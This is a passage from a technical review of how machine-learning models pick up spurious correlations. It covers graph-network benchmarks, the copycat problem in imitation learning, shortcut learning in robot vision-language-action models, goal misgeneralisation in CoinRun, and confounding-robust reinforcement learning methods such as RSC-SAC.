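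The ranking of the older methods depends on who runs the experiment. Three studies from 2025 report accuracy on GOOD-Motif with a new base. The last row comes from *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Standard training | DIR | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 60.9% | 64.4% | 76.2% |
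| Yao and colleagues | 68.7% | 62.1% | 91.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues | 63.8% | 40.0% | 82.5% |

DIR is 3.5 points better than standard training in one study, 6.6 points worse in another and almost 24 points worse in the third. Results also vary within studies. In Yao and colleagues' four runs, the standard deviation was 8.8 points for DIR and 10.9 for CIGA, but only 0.4 for PrunE. PrunE's 23-point lead over standard training is too large to be chance, though its lead was only 2.3 points on HIV molecules with new scaffolds. In every study, the new method ranks first, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its competitors.

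The results also depend on the kind of shift. No training graph in the covariate split has a path as its base, so the network can't have learned that paths go with a particular label. The split mainly tests whether an unfamiliar base causes errors. For concept shift, which is closer to the problem of spurious correlations, Yao and colleagues report 81.4% for standard training and 90.3% for PrunE. Standard training did better with a changed correlation than with an unfamiliar base, which leaves less room for a correction to improve the result.

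Sui and colleagues also report 81.4% for standard training on GOOD-Motif, so they probably used the concept-shift split. In their comparison, DIR scored 72.1% and CIGA 75.0%, both below standard training, while their own method scored 87.0%. Yao and colleagues, however, report 81.7% for CIGA.

A method can even help with one kind of shift and harm with the other. *GOOD* notes that DIR did well on GOOD-HIV when the relation between size and label changed, but failed when the sizes changed. Results from 2025 show the same pattern. Sui and colleagues report 72.6% for DIR and 63.3% for standard training, while Shen and colleagues report 57.7% and 59.2% on the covariate split. The choice of method therefore depends on whether new data will contain unfamiliar structures or familiar structures with a different relation to the label.

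The choice is rarely this clear with real data. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that GOOD can produce its pure shifts properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features to real ones. Large gains on the synthetic GOOD-Motif are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on molecules, and the smaller gains on GOOD-HIV and DrugOOD are a better guide.

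### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

Most newer methods don't use environment labels. In October 2025, Qiu and colleagues observed that the values in a graph network's internal representation shrink when its input is unfamiliar. They reasoned that a subgraph that consistently produces large values is likely to be the core, because the core varies least between environments. Their method trains a selector to choose such subgraphs, keeping about half of the edges. It scored 73.2% on GOOD-HIV with new scaffolds, compared with 69.6% for standard training.

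The reward for large numbers may not be the main reason for these gains. In a separate test on GOOD-Motif, removing it lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.1%, and adding it to standard training did not help. The reward did improve the selection slightly, raising the share of selected edges that belonged to the true motif from 69% to 74%.

In December 2025, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta argued in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* that the usual measures of information are too coarse to separate core from spurious parts, so the learned representations often retain spurious components. They divide the information that two parts of a graph carry about the label into what only one part provides, what both provide and what only the combination provides. In Spurious-Motif, the base provides no information about the label that the motif does not also provide,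 so all of the base's information is shared. Their method alternates between estimating this shared information and training the network to increase it, while also separating the two parts.

*Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (February 2026) fine-tunes the network and its classifier on altered training examples. It reports the best results on 12 of 13 GOOD and DrugOOD datasets, with gains over standard training of up to 24.5% on GOOD-Motif with larger graphs and 12.7% on EC50 with new assays. As in the earlier studies, the largest gain was on artificial graphs.

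Spurious features also affect graph neural networks that label individual nodes. *SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) gives the example of predicting which researchers in a network work on AI. Collaborators' fields are a reliable clue, but if many AI researchers in the data happen to be students, the model may also learn to use student status. It could then misclassify an AI researcher in industry, even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Methods designed only for test data that differ from the training data overlook such errors.

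Zhang and Dai compute two quantities for each node. One measures the statistical dependence between the node's representation and the predicted class, and the other measures how strongly the representation influences the prediction. They treat high dependence with low influence as a sign of a spurious correlation, and fine-tune the network with the loss

max(0, dependence − influence)

They report better results than earlier methods both with and without a shift. But the loss is zero whenever influence exceeds dependence, so the network could continue to rely heavily on a spurious feature.

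A user can check with little compute whether a task requires a graph network. Von Moos and colleagues found that boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, were often competitive with graph networks across 26 datasets when given simple features and structural measurements of each graph. On such a dataset, a high score does not show that a network has found the right subgraph. If simple measurements such as size predict the label almost as well as the corrected network does, the network may still be relying on them.

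## Correcting policies that imitate an expert

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning in which the input is what the expert observed at one moment and the label is the action the expert took. But because a policy's actions affect what it observes next, its test data depend on its own behaviour. A correlation that held throughout the expert's driving can fail as soon as the policy starts to drive.

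### The brake light and the copycat problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies trained on the same driving videos. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the videos, the light almost always accompanies braking, so the first policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never brakes. The second policy has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives well. The first policy's error is called causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

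The brake light is harmful because it reveals the previous action, which the car's speed or two consecutive video frames can also reveal. Suppose the expert repeats the last action in 95% of steps. The rule "repeat the last action" then scores 95% on held-out recordings, while a policy that responds to traffic but errs in 6% of steps scores only 94%. But when the rule controls the car, it repeats its own last action instead of the expert's, so a moving car never starts to brake and a car waiting at a red light never sets off.

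*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer past actions from its input. To detect it, they trained small networks to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopper, the prediction error was eight times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Some clones controlling a "half-cheetah", a two-legged running robot, never started to move.

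Driving experiments show the same conflict between prediction and control. Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. De Haan and colleagues reproduce their results.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
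| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a great deal (by ±5.72 and ±2.55), so that difference alone would be weak evidence, but the policy with history did worse on all three driving measures. Wang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and de Haan and colleagues interpret the result as causal confusion.

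In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) took recordings of real traffic and kept the history fixed, but gave the car new goals, such as turning left instead of going straight. They then let a planner trained by imitation drive in a simulator. It reached 51.0% of the original goals but only 20.6% in the test with new goals. Some of this drop occurred simply because the planner follows the most probable of six predicted paths, whatever the goal. When Zhou and colleagues had it follow the path that ended nearest the goal, it succeeded 30.8% of the time.

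### Asking the expert online

The best-known remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

In DAgger, if a policy that copies its previous action waits through a green light, the expert labels those moments "drive". The previous action was "wait", so repeating it no longer fits the data. Nobody has to know which feature is spurious, but DAgger needs an expert who remains available and a safe place for a bad policy to act. People also find it hard to say what they would do at each instant while the policy is steering.

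### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues use the ability to intervene more selectively. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset leads to good behaviour:

1. Describe each observation by n separate quantities, X₁ to Xₙ. For images, another network first compresses each picture into 30 or 50 numbers that should vary independently.
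2. For each training example, draw a random list G of n zeros and ones. Multiply each input by its entry in G, which hides the inputs marked zero, and train the network to predict the expert's action:

   action = f(X₁G₁, …, XₙGₙ, G₁, …, Gₙ)

3. Choose a subset by reward. Run the policy for one subset through a whole episode and record the total reward. After each episode, fit a linear regression that gives every input a weight, and favour inputs with high weights when drawing the next subset.
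4. Alternatively, choose a subset by asking the expert. Find situations in which the policies for different subsets disagree most, ask the expert to act there, and prefer the subsets that agree with the answers.

De Haan and colleagues call this a graph-parameterised policy, because each list G represents a causal graph of which inputs influence the expert. Steps 3 and 4 are two forms of targeted intervention. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, but the regression estimates only 30 weights and a constant. This shortcut assumes that the inputs' contributions are roughly additive.

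Tests of the method used two control tasks and three Atari games, with the previous action added to the inputs. In the control tasks, choosing by reward identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Choosing by expert queries also worked, whereas DAgger needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other to earn similar rewards. Expert queries were ineffective in the Atari games, probably because policies that agree more with the expert do not always score higher.

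The method also depends on having separate inputs, because if every input carries some information about the brake light, no subset excludes it. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs of one control task with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with step 3 and from −140 to −165 with step 4.

### Removing the previous action

Someone who already suspects the previous action can try to remove it using recordings alone. Wen and colleagues do this with an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Hiding the previous action completely would be a mistake, since an expert who usually repeats actions makes it nearly the same as the action to be predicted. Their adversary therefore also receives the current action:

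1. An encoder turns the current and past observations into features.
2. A decoder predicts the expert's current action from the features.
3. The adversary predicts the previous action from the features and the current action.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to help the decoder and hinder the adversary.
5. A further penalty limits how much information the features can carry.

The encoder has to remove information that predicts the previous action only when the current action doesn't already predict it, such as when the expert starts to brake. While the expert keeps driving, the current action is enough to predict the previous one, so removing that information has no benefit.

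The table shows average rewards in three of the six tasks. Wen and colleagues hid the robots' velocities, which makes past observations useful.

| Method | What it needs besides recordings | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current observation | Nothing | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | Nothing | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Adversary and penalty | Knowing that the previous action is the problem | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
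| De Haan and colleagues' method | 100 interactions with the environment | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger | 100 expert queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger | 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | – | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

On the hopper, the adversary without the penalty in step 5 raised the error on held-out recordings more than tenfold but also more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. A developer who chose between the two policies by prediction error would have picked the one with the lower reward. De Haan and colleagues' method did poorly here, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its difficulty separating the inputs.

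The adversary gave no significant improvement on images. For these, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, change what the history is used for:

1. A memory network reads the current and past frames. It learns to predict the change in the expert's action, which is the current action minus the previous one.
2. A policy network reads only the current frame and the memory network's internal features, and predicts the action itself.
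3. Training blocks the policy network's error signal from reaching the memory network, so the policy cannot reshape the memory to suit itself.

If the expert's acceleration is 0.5 for three steps and then −1, the changes are 0, 0 and −1.5. Repeating the last action doesn't help predict these changes, so the memory network has to detect events that make the expert change actions. The method works entirely offline but requires recorded actions whose differences are meaningful.

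Chuang and colleagues tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. The table shows the number of successful drives in the town used for training. The fourth row shows results for an earlier method that gives more weight to moments when the expert's action changes unexpectedly. This resembles reweighting rare groups in classification, with changes of action as the rare group.

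| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current frame | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Cloning, with past frames | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| Adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on changes of action | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Residual action prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

Unlike in Wang and colleagues' results, history helped here even without a correction, so deleting it would have been worse than leaving the policy uncorrected. Chuang and colleagues had withheld the car's speed, and a single frame does not show how anything is moving.

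In another test, Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the policy kept driving, then replaced all past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. This change made the ordinary policy with history stop in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for residual action prediction.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the previous action, which should have preserved the shortcut, the policy still completed 47.0 drives in dense traffic. Most of the gain over 34.1 drives may therefore come from giving the current frame its own path through the network.

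### The case for covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the fault is covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, rather than causal confusion. Feedback causes the shift, because one wrong action leads to a situation in which the next is more likely to be wrong. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the policy can observe everything that influences the expert's action, including the previous action, so no hidden cause can mislead it. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's behaviour.

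Suppose a policy errs in a share ε of the steps it trains on, and a run lasts T steps. The expected number of errors in a run is then bounded by

T² × ε for behavioural cloning

T × ε for DAgger

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, these bounds are 10 errors and 0.1 errors. Cloning does not always do that badly, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- Easy: the network can represent the expert exactly, so collecting more data is enough.
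- "Goldilocks": the network cannot represent the expert exactly, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally.
- Hard: the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits, and only further questions to the expert can help.

For the middle regime, they propose running the policy in a simulator and giving each recorded situation the weight

weight = how often the policy visits it / how often the expert visits it

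If the policy spends 10% of its time standing at green lights and the expert spends 1%, the expert's recordings of that situation get ten times the weight. With accurate weights, the error bound is again proportional to T × ε, and the expert doesn't have to answer any new questions. The method needs an accurate simulator and a good estimate of the ratio between the two frequencies.

Plain cloning already came close to the expert on standard benchmarks, scoring 3,258 against 3,554 on the hopper, so a correction could show little benefit there. Spencer and colleagues also repeated some experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak. They report that it gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

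De Haan and colleagues' results partly fit the covariate-shift account, since policies that saw the previous action sometimes caught up when given many more demonstrations. But Wen and colleagues' clones fell far short of the expert once the velocities were hidden, so good scores with complete observations do not settle which account is right. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. For someone correcting a policy, the main disagreement is whether to remove the misleading feature (the causal account) or keep it and train on the situations the policy actually reaches (the covariate-shift account).

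### When more data cannot remove the shortcut

In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, described a case where copying is an exact solution of the training problem. They start with a large robot model that they leave unchanged and train a small network to correct it. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the small network learns from

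label = operator's action − base model's action

At test time, the robot adds the small network's output to the base model's action. If the small network receives that action as an input, it can learn to cancel it. Suppose the base model's action is to move 10 mm and the operator moves 7 mm, so the label is −3. The network can output −3 by predicting 7 from the camera images and subtracting the 10 it was given. The sum is then the small network's prediction of 7, so the small network has to do the whole task alone.

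Guo and colleagues prove that, if the small network sees the base action, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, whatever the training data. The base action is part of the label, unlike the misleading input in the brake-light example, which only happens to predict it, so collecting more data can't break the connection.

The theorem does not show that the result must be bad, since cloning the operator would work well with enough corrections. It also doesn't fully explain the remedy, which is to withhold the base action and give the network only the size of the intended movement. If the base model always produces the same action for the same images and robot position, a powerful enough network could compute the base action from them, and the two problems would again be equivalent. The remedy probably helps in practice because it makes the subtraction hard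 for a small network to learn from a few corrections.

The experiments support the remedy. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time. A correction network without the base action raised this to 95.0%, while one with the base action lowered it to 40.0%. In a real task of inserting plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the base model with a variant of DAgger, using the same amount of human work, raised it to 20.0%. Each of these figures comes from only 30 attempts.

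### Robots that ignore the instruction

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on networks pretrained on images and text. They receive camera images and a written instruction, and mostly learn by imitation. Their training data often show each scene with only one task, so a model can infer the task from the scene alone. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this by training one model with instructions and another without them.

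| Test tasks | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the only test in which the same scene comes with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. A high score on the other tests is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions. The table does not prove that models trained with instructions ignore them, and in LIBERO Goal they clearly don't.

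Direct evidence comes from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They asked three policies trained on a collection of over a million robot episodes to put a spoon on a towel. All three went for a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues blame the way such collections combine many small datasets, each with its own tasks and camera positions. For two equally large datasets that share neither, they derive

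strength of the link between task and viewpoint = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and of viewpoints within each dataset, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the strength falls to 0.33.

Variety in the training data helps only if it is independent of the task. Giving every task its own viewpoint increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but reduced success on new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero. On a real robot arm, a model called π0 was trained with one object seen from one camera position and another object seen from a second. It succeeded in 20% of tests when the positions were swapped. After Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both positions, it succeeded in 75%. Generating artificial views of the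 original recordings instead raised success to 55%.

Lian and colleagues instead change the training objective. Their model processes each example once with access to the image alone and once with the instruction as well. Besides predicting the expert's action, training increases

log p(instruction | image, action features) − log p(instruction | image)

which is high when the planned action reveals something about the instruction that the image does not. On a simulated test with unfamiliar scenes, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. This objective still needs some variety in the data. If every scene has exactly one instruction, the image already reveals it and the action has nothing to add.

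A policy can also follow the instruction in the wrong way. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models by moving objects or asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three models went to the location from the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had been during training, even if it had been moved.

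In π0.5, the object's name still directed attention to where the object had been moved. Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one at a time, in 200 trials with moved objects. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route, which bypasses the image, increased them to 64. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict between the two routes.

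Their correction strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts that of the direct route each time the model computes a movement. It needs access to the model's internals but no retraining. On a larger test with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) also traces how such models use visual cues internally, and finds that in early layers the cues pull the planned action towards the wrong task. Only some models correct this in later layers, so a correction designed for one model may not suit another.

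## Correcting policies trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent has no expert to copy. It tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Researchers describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent observes a state s_t, chooses an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

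value = expected sum of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps in an episode.

### What acting can and cannot rule out

Choosing one's own actions removes one source of spurious correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates this with a farmer who wants to know how slippery the pavement gets after a lawn sprinkler runs for ten minutes. Days on which the sprinkler happened to run that long differ from other days in season and rainfall, so records of those days mix the sprinkler's effect with the effects of season and rainfall. If the farmer sets the sprinkler to ten minutes, the season no longer determines how long it runs. Similarly, an agent that learned by trial and error would soon discover that waiting for the brake light does not stop the car.

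An agent controls only its own actions. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity links traffic to the time of day, and nothing the car does can separate them. However long it trains, it never drives through heavy traffic in the dark, so it may fail when a special event fills the roads one evening.

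An agent can also create correlations through its own habits. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies this effect, known as policy confounding. Suppose an agent always takes the same route and passes a poster just before it has to turn. It can learn to turn at the poster, which fails as soon as it arrives by another route. Suau shows that a common training technique reduces the problem. The technique updates the policy according to each action's advantage:

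advantage = expected return of the action − average expected return under the current policy

If two actions have expected returns of 1 and 0 and the policy picks the first 90% of the time, the average return is 0.9 and the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The first action therefore gets only a small update, and how often the policy already picks an action has less influence on what the network learns.

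### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward had been correct throughout training, but agents could earn as much of it by heading right as by seeking the coin.

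The training levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin, so variety alone did not help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then placed it at random within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

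Sometimes the training data do not determine the right goal. One agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training did not indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so somebody has to supply that information. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, lets an agent continue learning without reward on levels with the coin in new places, and reports that the agent generalises to the correct goal.

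Langosco and colleagues also examined what their agent's critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and its actor, which chooses actions, had each learned. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The critic and actor had learned different wrong goals, so correcting the critic might not correct the agent's behaviour.

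### Preparing for a change in the hidden cause

Ding and colleagues add the hidden cause to the decision process. In their state-confounded process, every step draws a value c_t that the agent never sees, and each part i of the next state depends on it:

c_t is drawn from a distribution P

part i of s_{t+1} is drawn from P_i(· | s_t, a_t, c_t)

For the self-driving car, c_t might be the level of human activity, which influences the traffic. The robust version of the process looks for the policy that does best in the worst case:

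robust value = lowest value over all distributions of c within a distance σ of P

This resembles Group DRO, with hidden causes in the place of groups.

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also considers a worst case, but it allows any change in the transition probabilities up to a certain size. A limit small enough to cover only sensor noise leaves out heavy traffic at night, and raising it to include the traffic also lets in many changes that could never happen, which makes the policy too cautious. Changing only the hidden cause produces large changes of the relevant kind, such as heavy traffic at night.

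Ding and colleagues prove that, for some processes, their robust policy earns at least T/8 more in its worst case than the policy from ordinary robust learning, whatever limit ordinary robust learning uses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so T/8 is an eighth of the highest possible total.

The proof constructs a process with two actions, A and B, in which only the first choice matters. During training the hidden cause is always 0. Action A then keeps the agent in a state that pays 1 per step, while B leads to a state that pays nothing. If the hidden cause is 1, the outcomes are reversed. Ordinary robust learning chooses A, because general disturbances never make B the better choice. If the hidden cause becomes 1 with probability 3/4, the expected totals are:

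always A: 1 + (T − 1)/4

A or B with equal probability: 1 + (T − 1)/2

With T = 101, these are 26 and 51. But if nothing changes after training, always choosing A earns 101 and the random choice still earns 51, so in this example the protection roughly halves the reward.

Ding and colleagues state the theorem for every σ above 1/2, but the gap in their example, (σ − 1/2) × (T − 1), reaches T/8 for every T only when σ is at least 3/4. At σ = 0.6, the gap is 0.1 × (T − 1), which is below T/8 for any episode length. The theorem also shows only that such processes exist, not that real tasks resemble them.

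### Swapping one feature at a time

In practice, nobody knows the hidden cause or how it affects the state. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, therefore imitates its effect by recombining observed states. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The agent acts, and the algorithm stores every state, action, reward and next state.
2. From each batch of stored steps, it selects a share β to modify.
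3. In each selected state, it picks one feature at random and replaces its value with the value from another state in the batch.
4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow from the modified state.
5. SAC trains on the mixture of real and modified steps.

For step 3, the algorithm looks for a state that differs a great deal in the chosen feature and little in everything else. If i is the chosen feature, the score of a candidate is

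score = (difference in feature i)² / (sum of squared differences in all other features)

Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9, traffic 0.8 and speed 0.5, and the algorithm wants to replace the brightness.

| Candidate (brightness, traffic, speed) | Squared difference in brightness | Squared differences in the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.01 | 64 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |

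The rule selects the first candidate and uses its brightness, so the modified state is (0.1, 0.8, 0.5), which is heavy traffic at night. With only the second candidate in the batch, the result would have been (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), also heavy traffic in the dark. The rule can therefore create the combination of heavy traffic and darkness even if it never occurred in training.

However, the rule can give a near-duplicate a high score. A candidate with brightness 0.8, traffic 0.79 and speed 0.5 scores 0.01/0.0001 = 100 and would be selected, although it barely changes the brightness. A swap can also break a real causal link between features and produce a state that makes no sense, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

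The model in step 4 contains a table of zeros and ones that records which parts of the state and action influence which parts of the outcome. Its loss is

prediction error + λ × (size of the table's non-zero part)

The second term removes unnecessary links. Without it, the model might predict light traffic simply because the modified state is dark, which would restore the correlation that the swap broke.

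### Other ways to break the link

When the spurious features are already known, the simplest correction is to remove them from the policy's input. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this with CausalPPO, whose policy receives four core features and none of the eight spurious ones. This prevents the policy from relying on the spurious features, but the method does not identify which features are spurious.

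Image augmentation, which also helped against compression traces in photographs, changes the images an agent receives. Ding and colleagues point out that it requires knowing which changes are harmless and does not work on other types of input. It can vary the background behind a robot arm but cannot easily add traffic that behaves realistically.

Domain randomisation changes the simulator. The designer draws brightness and traffic independently in each episode, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random. Moving the coin in CoinRun works the same way. Domain randomisation is the most direct remedy, but it requires control over the environment and a good guess about what to vary, and neither is usually available in the real world.

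Bisimulation looks for a representation in which two states are close if they lead to the same rewards. It defines their distance roughly as

distance = difference in immediate reward + γ × distance between the likely next states

where γ is slightly below 1. If brightness affects neither the reward nor what happens next, a day and a night with the same traffic have distance zero and the policy can't tell them apart. However, if brightness helps to predict the coming traffic in the training city, the next states differ and the representation retains brightness.

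The methods most similar to RSC-SAC generate counterfactual transitions. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) introduced CoDA, which exchanges parts of recorded steps that did not influence each other at that moment. For instance, while a robot arm is not touching a cube, CoDA can combine the arm's movement from one recording with the cube's position from another, and the result is still physically correct. *MoCoDA* (2022) extends this by using a learned model to predict what follows from the new combinations. Both methods depend on knowing which parts are independent. In February 2025, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proposed estimating which state variables have a causal effect on the reward and swapping only the others. This protects the important variables but would not create new combinations of them.

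### Results on eight tasks

Ding and colleagues built four driving and four robot-arm tasks in simulators, each with a correlation that holds in training but not in the test. The table shows rewards after the change, scaled so that SAC's reward before the change is 1. The noise column shows results for an ordinary robust method that adds random noise to the state.

| Task | Regularity in training | SAC | SAC with noise | Bisimulation | MoCoDA | RSC-SAC |
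|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| Lift | A cube's colour matches its position | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | The shape of the dirt matches a cube's position | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | The other driver is aggressive | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
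| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Cube and plate are on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Door | Handle height matches the door's distance | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest reward on every task and lost almost nothing in the original environments, where it scored between 0.92 and 1.06. Training with added noise did worse than plain SAC on six of the eight tasks but helped against the disturbances it was designed for, so robustness to noise is evidently different from robustness to a broken correlation. With slight random noise in Lift, a noise-trained policy scored 0.96, RSC-SAC 0.94 and SAC 0.77.

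The comparison with bisimulation and MoCoDA is less informative because these agents had not learned the tasks properly. Even before the change, bisimulation scored 0.01 on Door and 0.12 on Stack, and MoCoDA scored between 0.41 and 0.79 across the tasks. Ding and colleagues also gave MoCoDA an approximate causal graph instead of the true one it expects.

In the first four tasks, an irrelevant feature accompanies a relevant one. In the last four, both features matter but appear in new combinations. Penalising the size of the network's input weights, to make SAC ignore what it does not need, improved robustness in the first four tasks. It did not help in the last four, because the policy needs both features and the agent has to experience the new combinations.

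Other parts of RSC-SAC are useful besides the swap. On Behavior, the reward was 0.66 without the swap, 0.51 without the table of causal links and 0.41 without the learned model, all far above SAC's 0.13. The share of modified data, β, mattered less. Values between 20% and 70% worked well, but above 80% the policy did badly both before and after the change.

All these tasks describe the state with 12 to 110 numbers, such as positions and speeds. In a camera image, no single number represents traffic, so swapping one input at a time would not produce a meaningful scene. Ding and colleagues suggest using generative models that separate the factors in an image, but have not tested them.

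### Learning from recordings without acting

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded actions and rewards, so it lacks the protection against confounding that comes from choosing its own actions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the typical problem, an unobserved confounder that influences both the recorded action and the reward.

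*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates it with an Atari ball game. The demonstrator sees the whole screen and hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner sees only its nearby surroundings, so in its data shots to the centre look excellent. Suppose the opponent is in a corner 30% of the time, and shots to the centre win 90% of the time then and 20% otherwise. The recordings show a 90% success rate, but a learner that always aims for the centre wins only

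0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

More recordings would only confirm the 90% figure. In the experiment, no variant of DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, learned an effective policy from these demonstrations. The learner performed worse when the demonstrations were added to its own experience.

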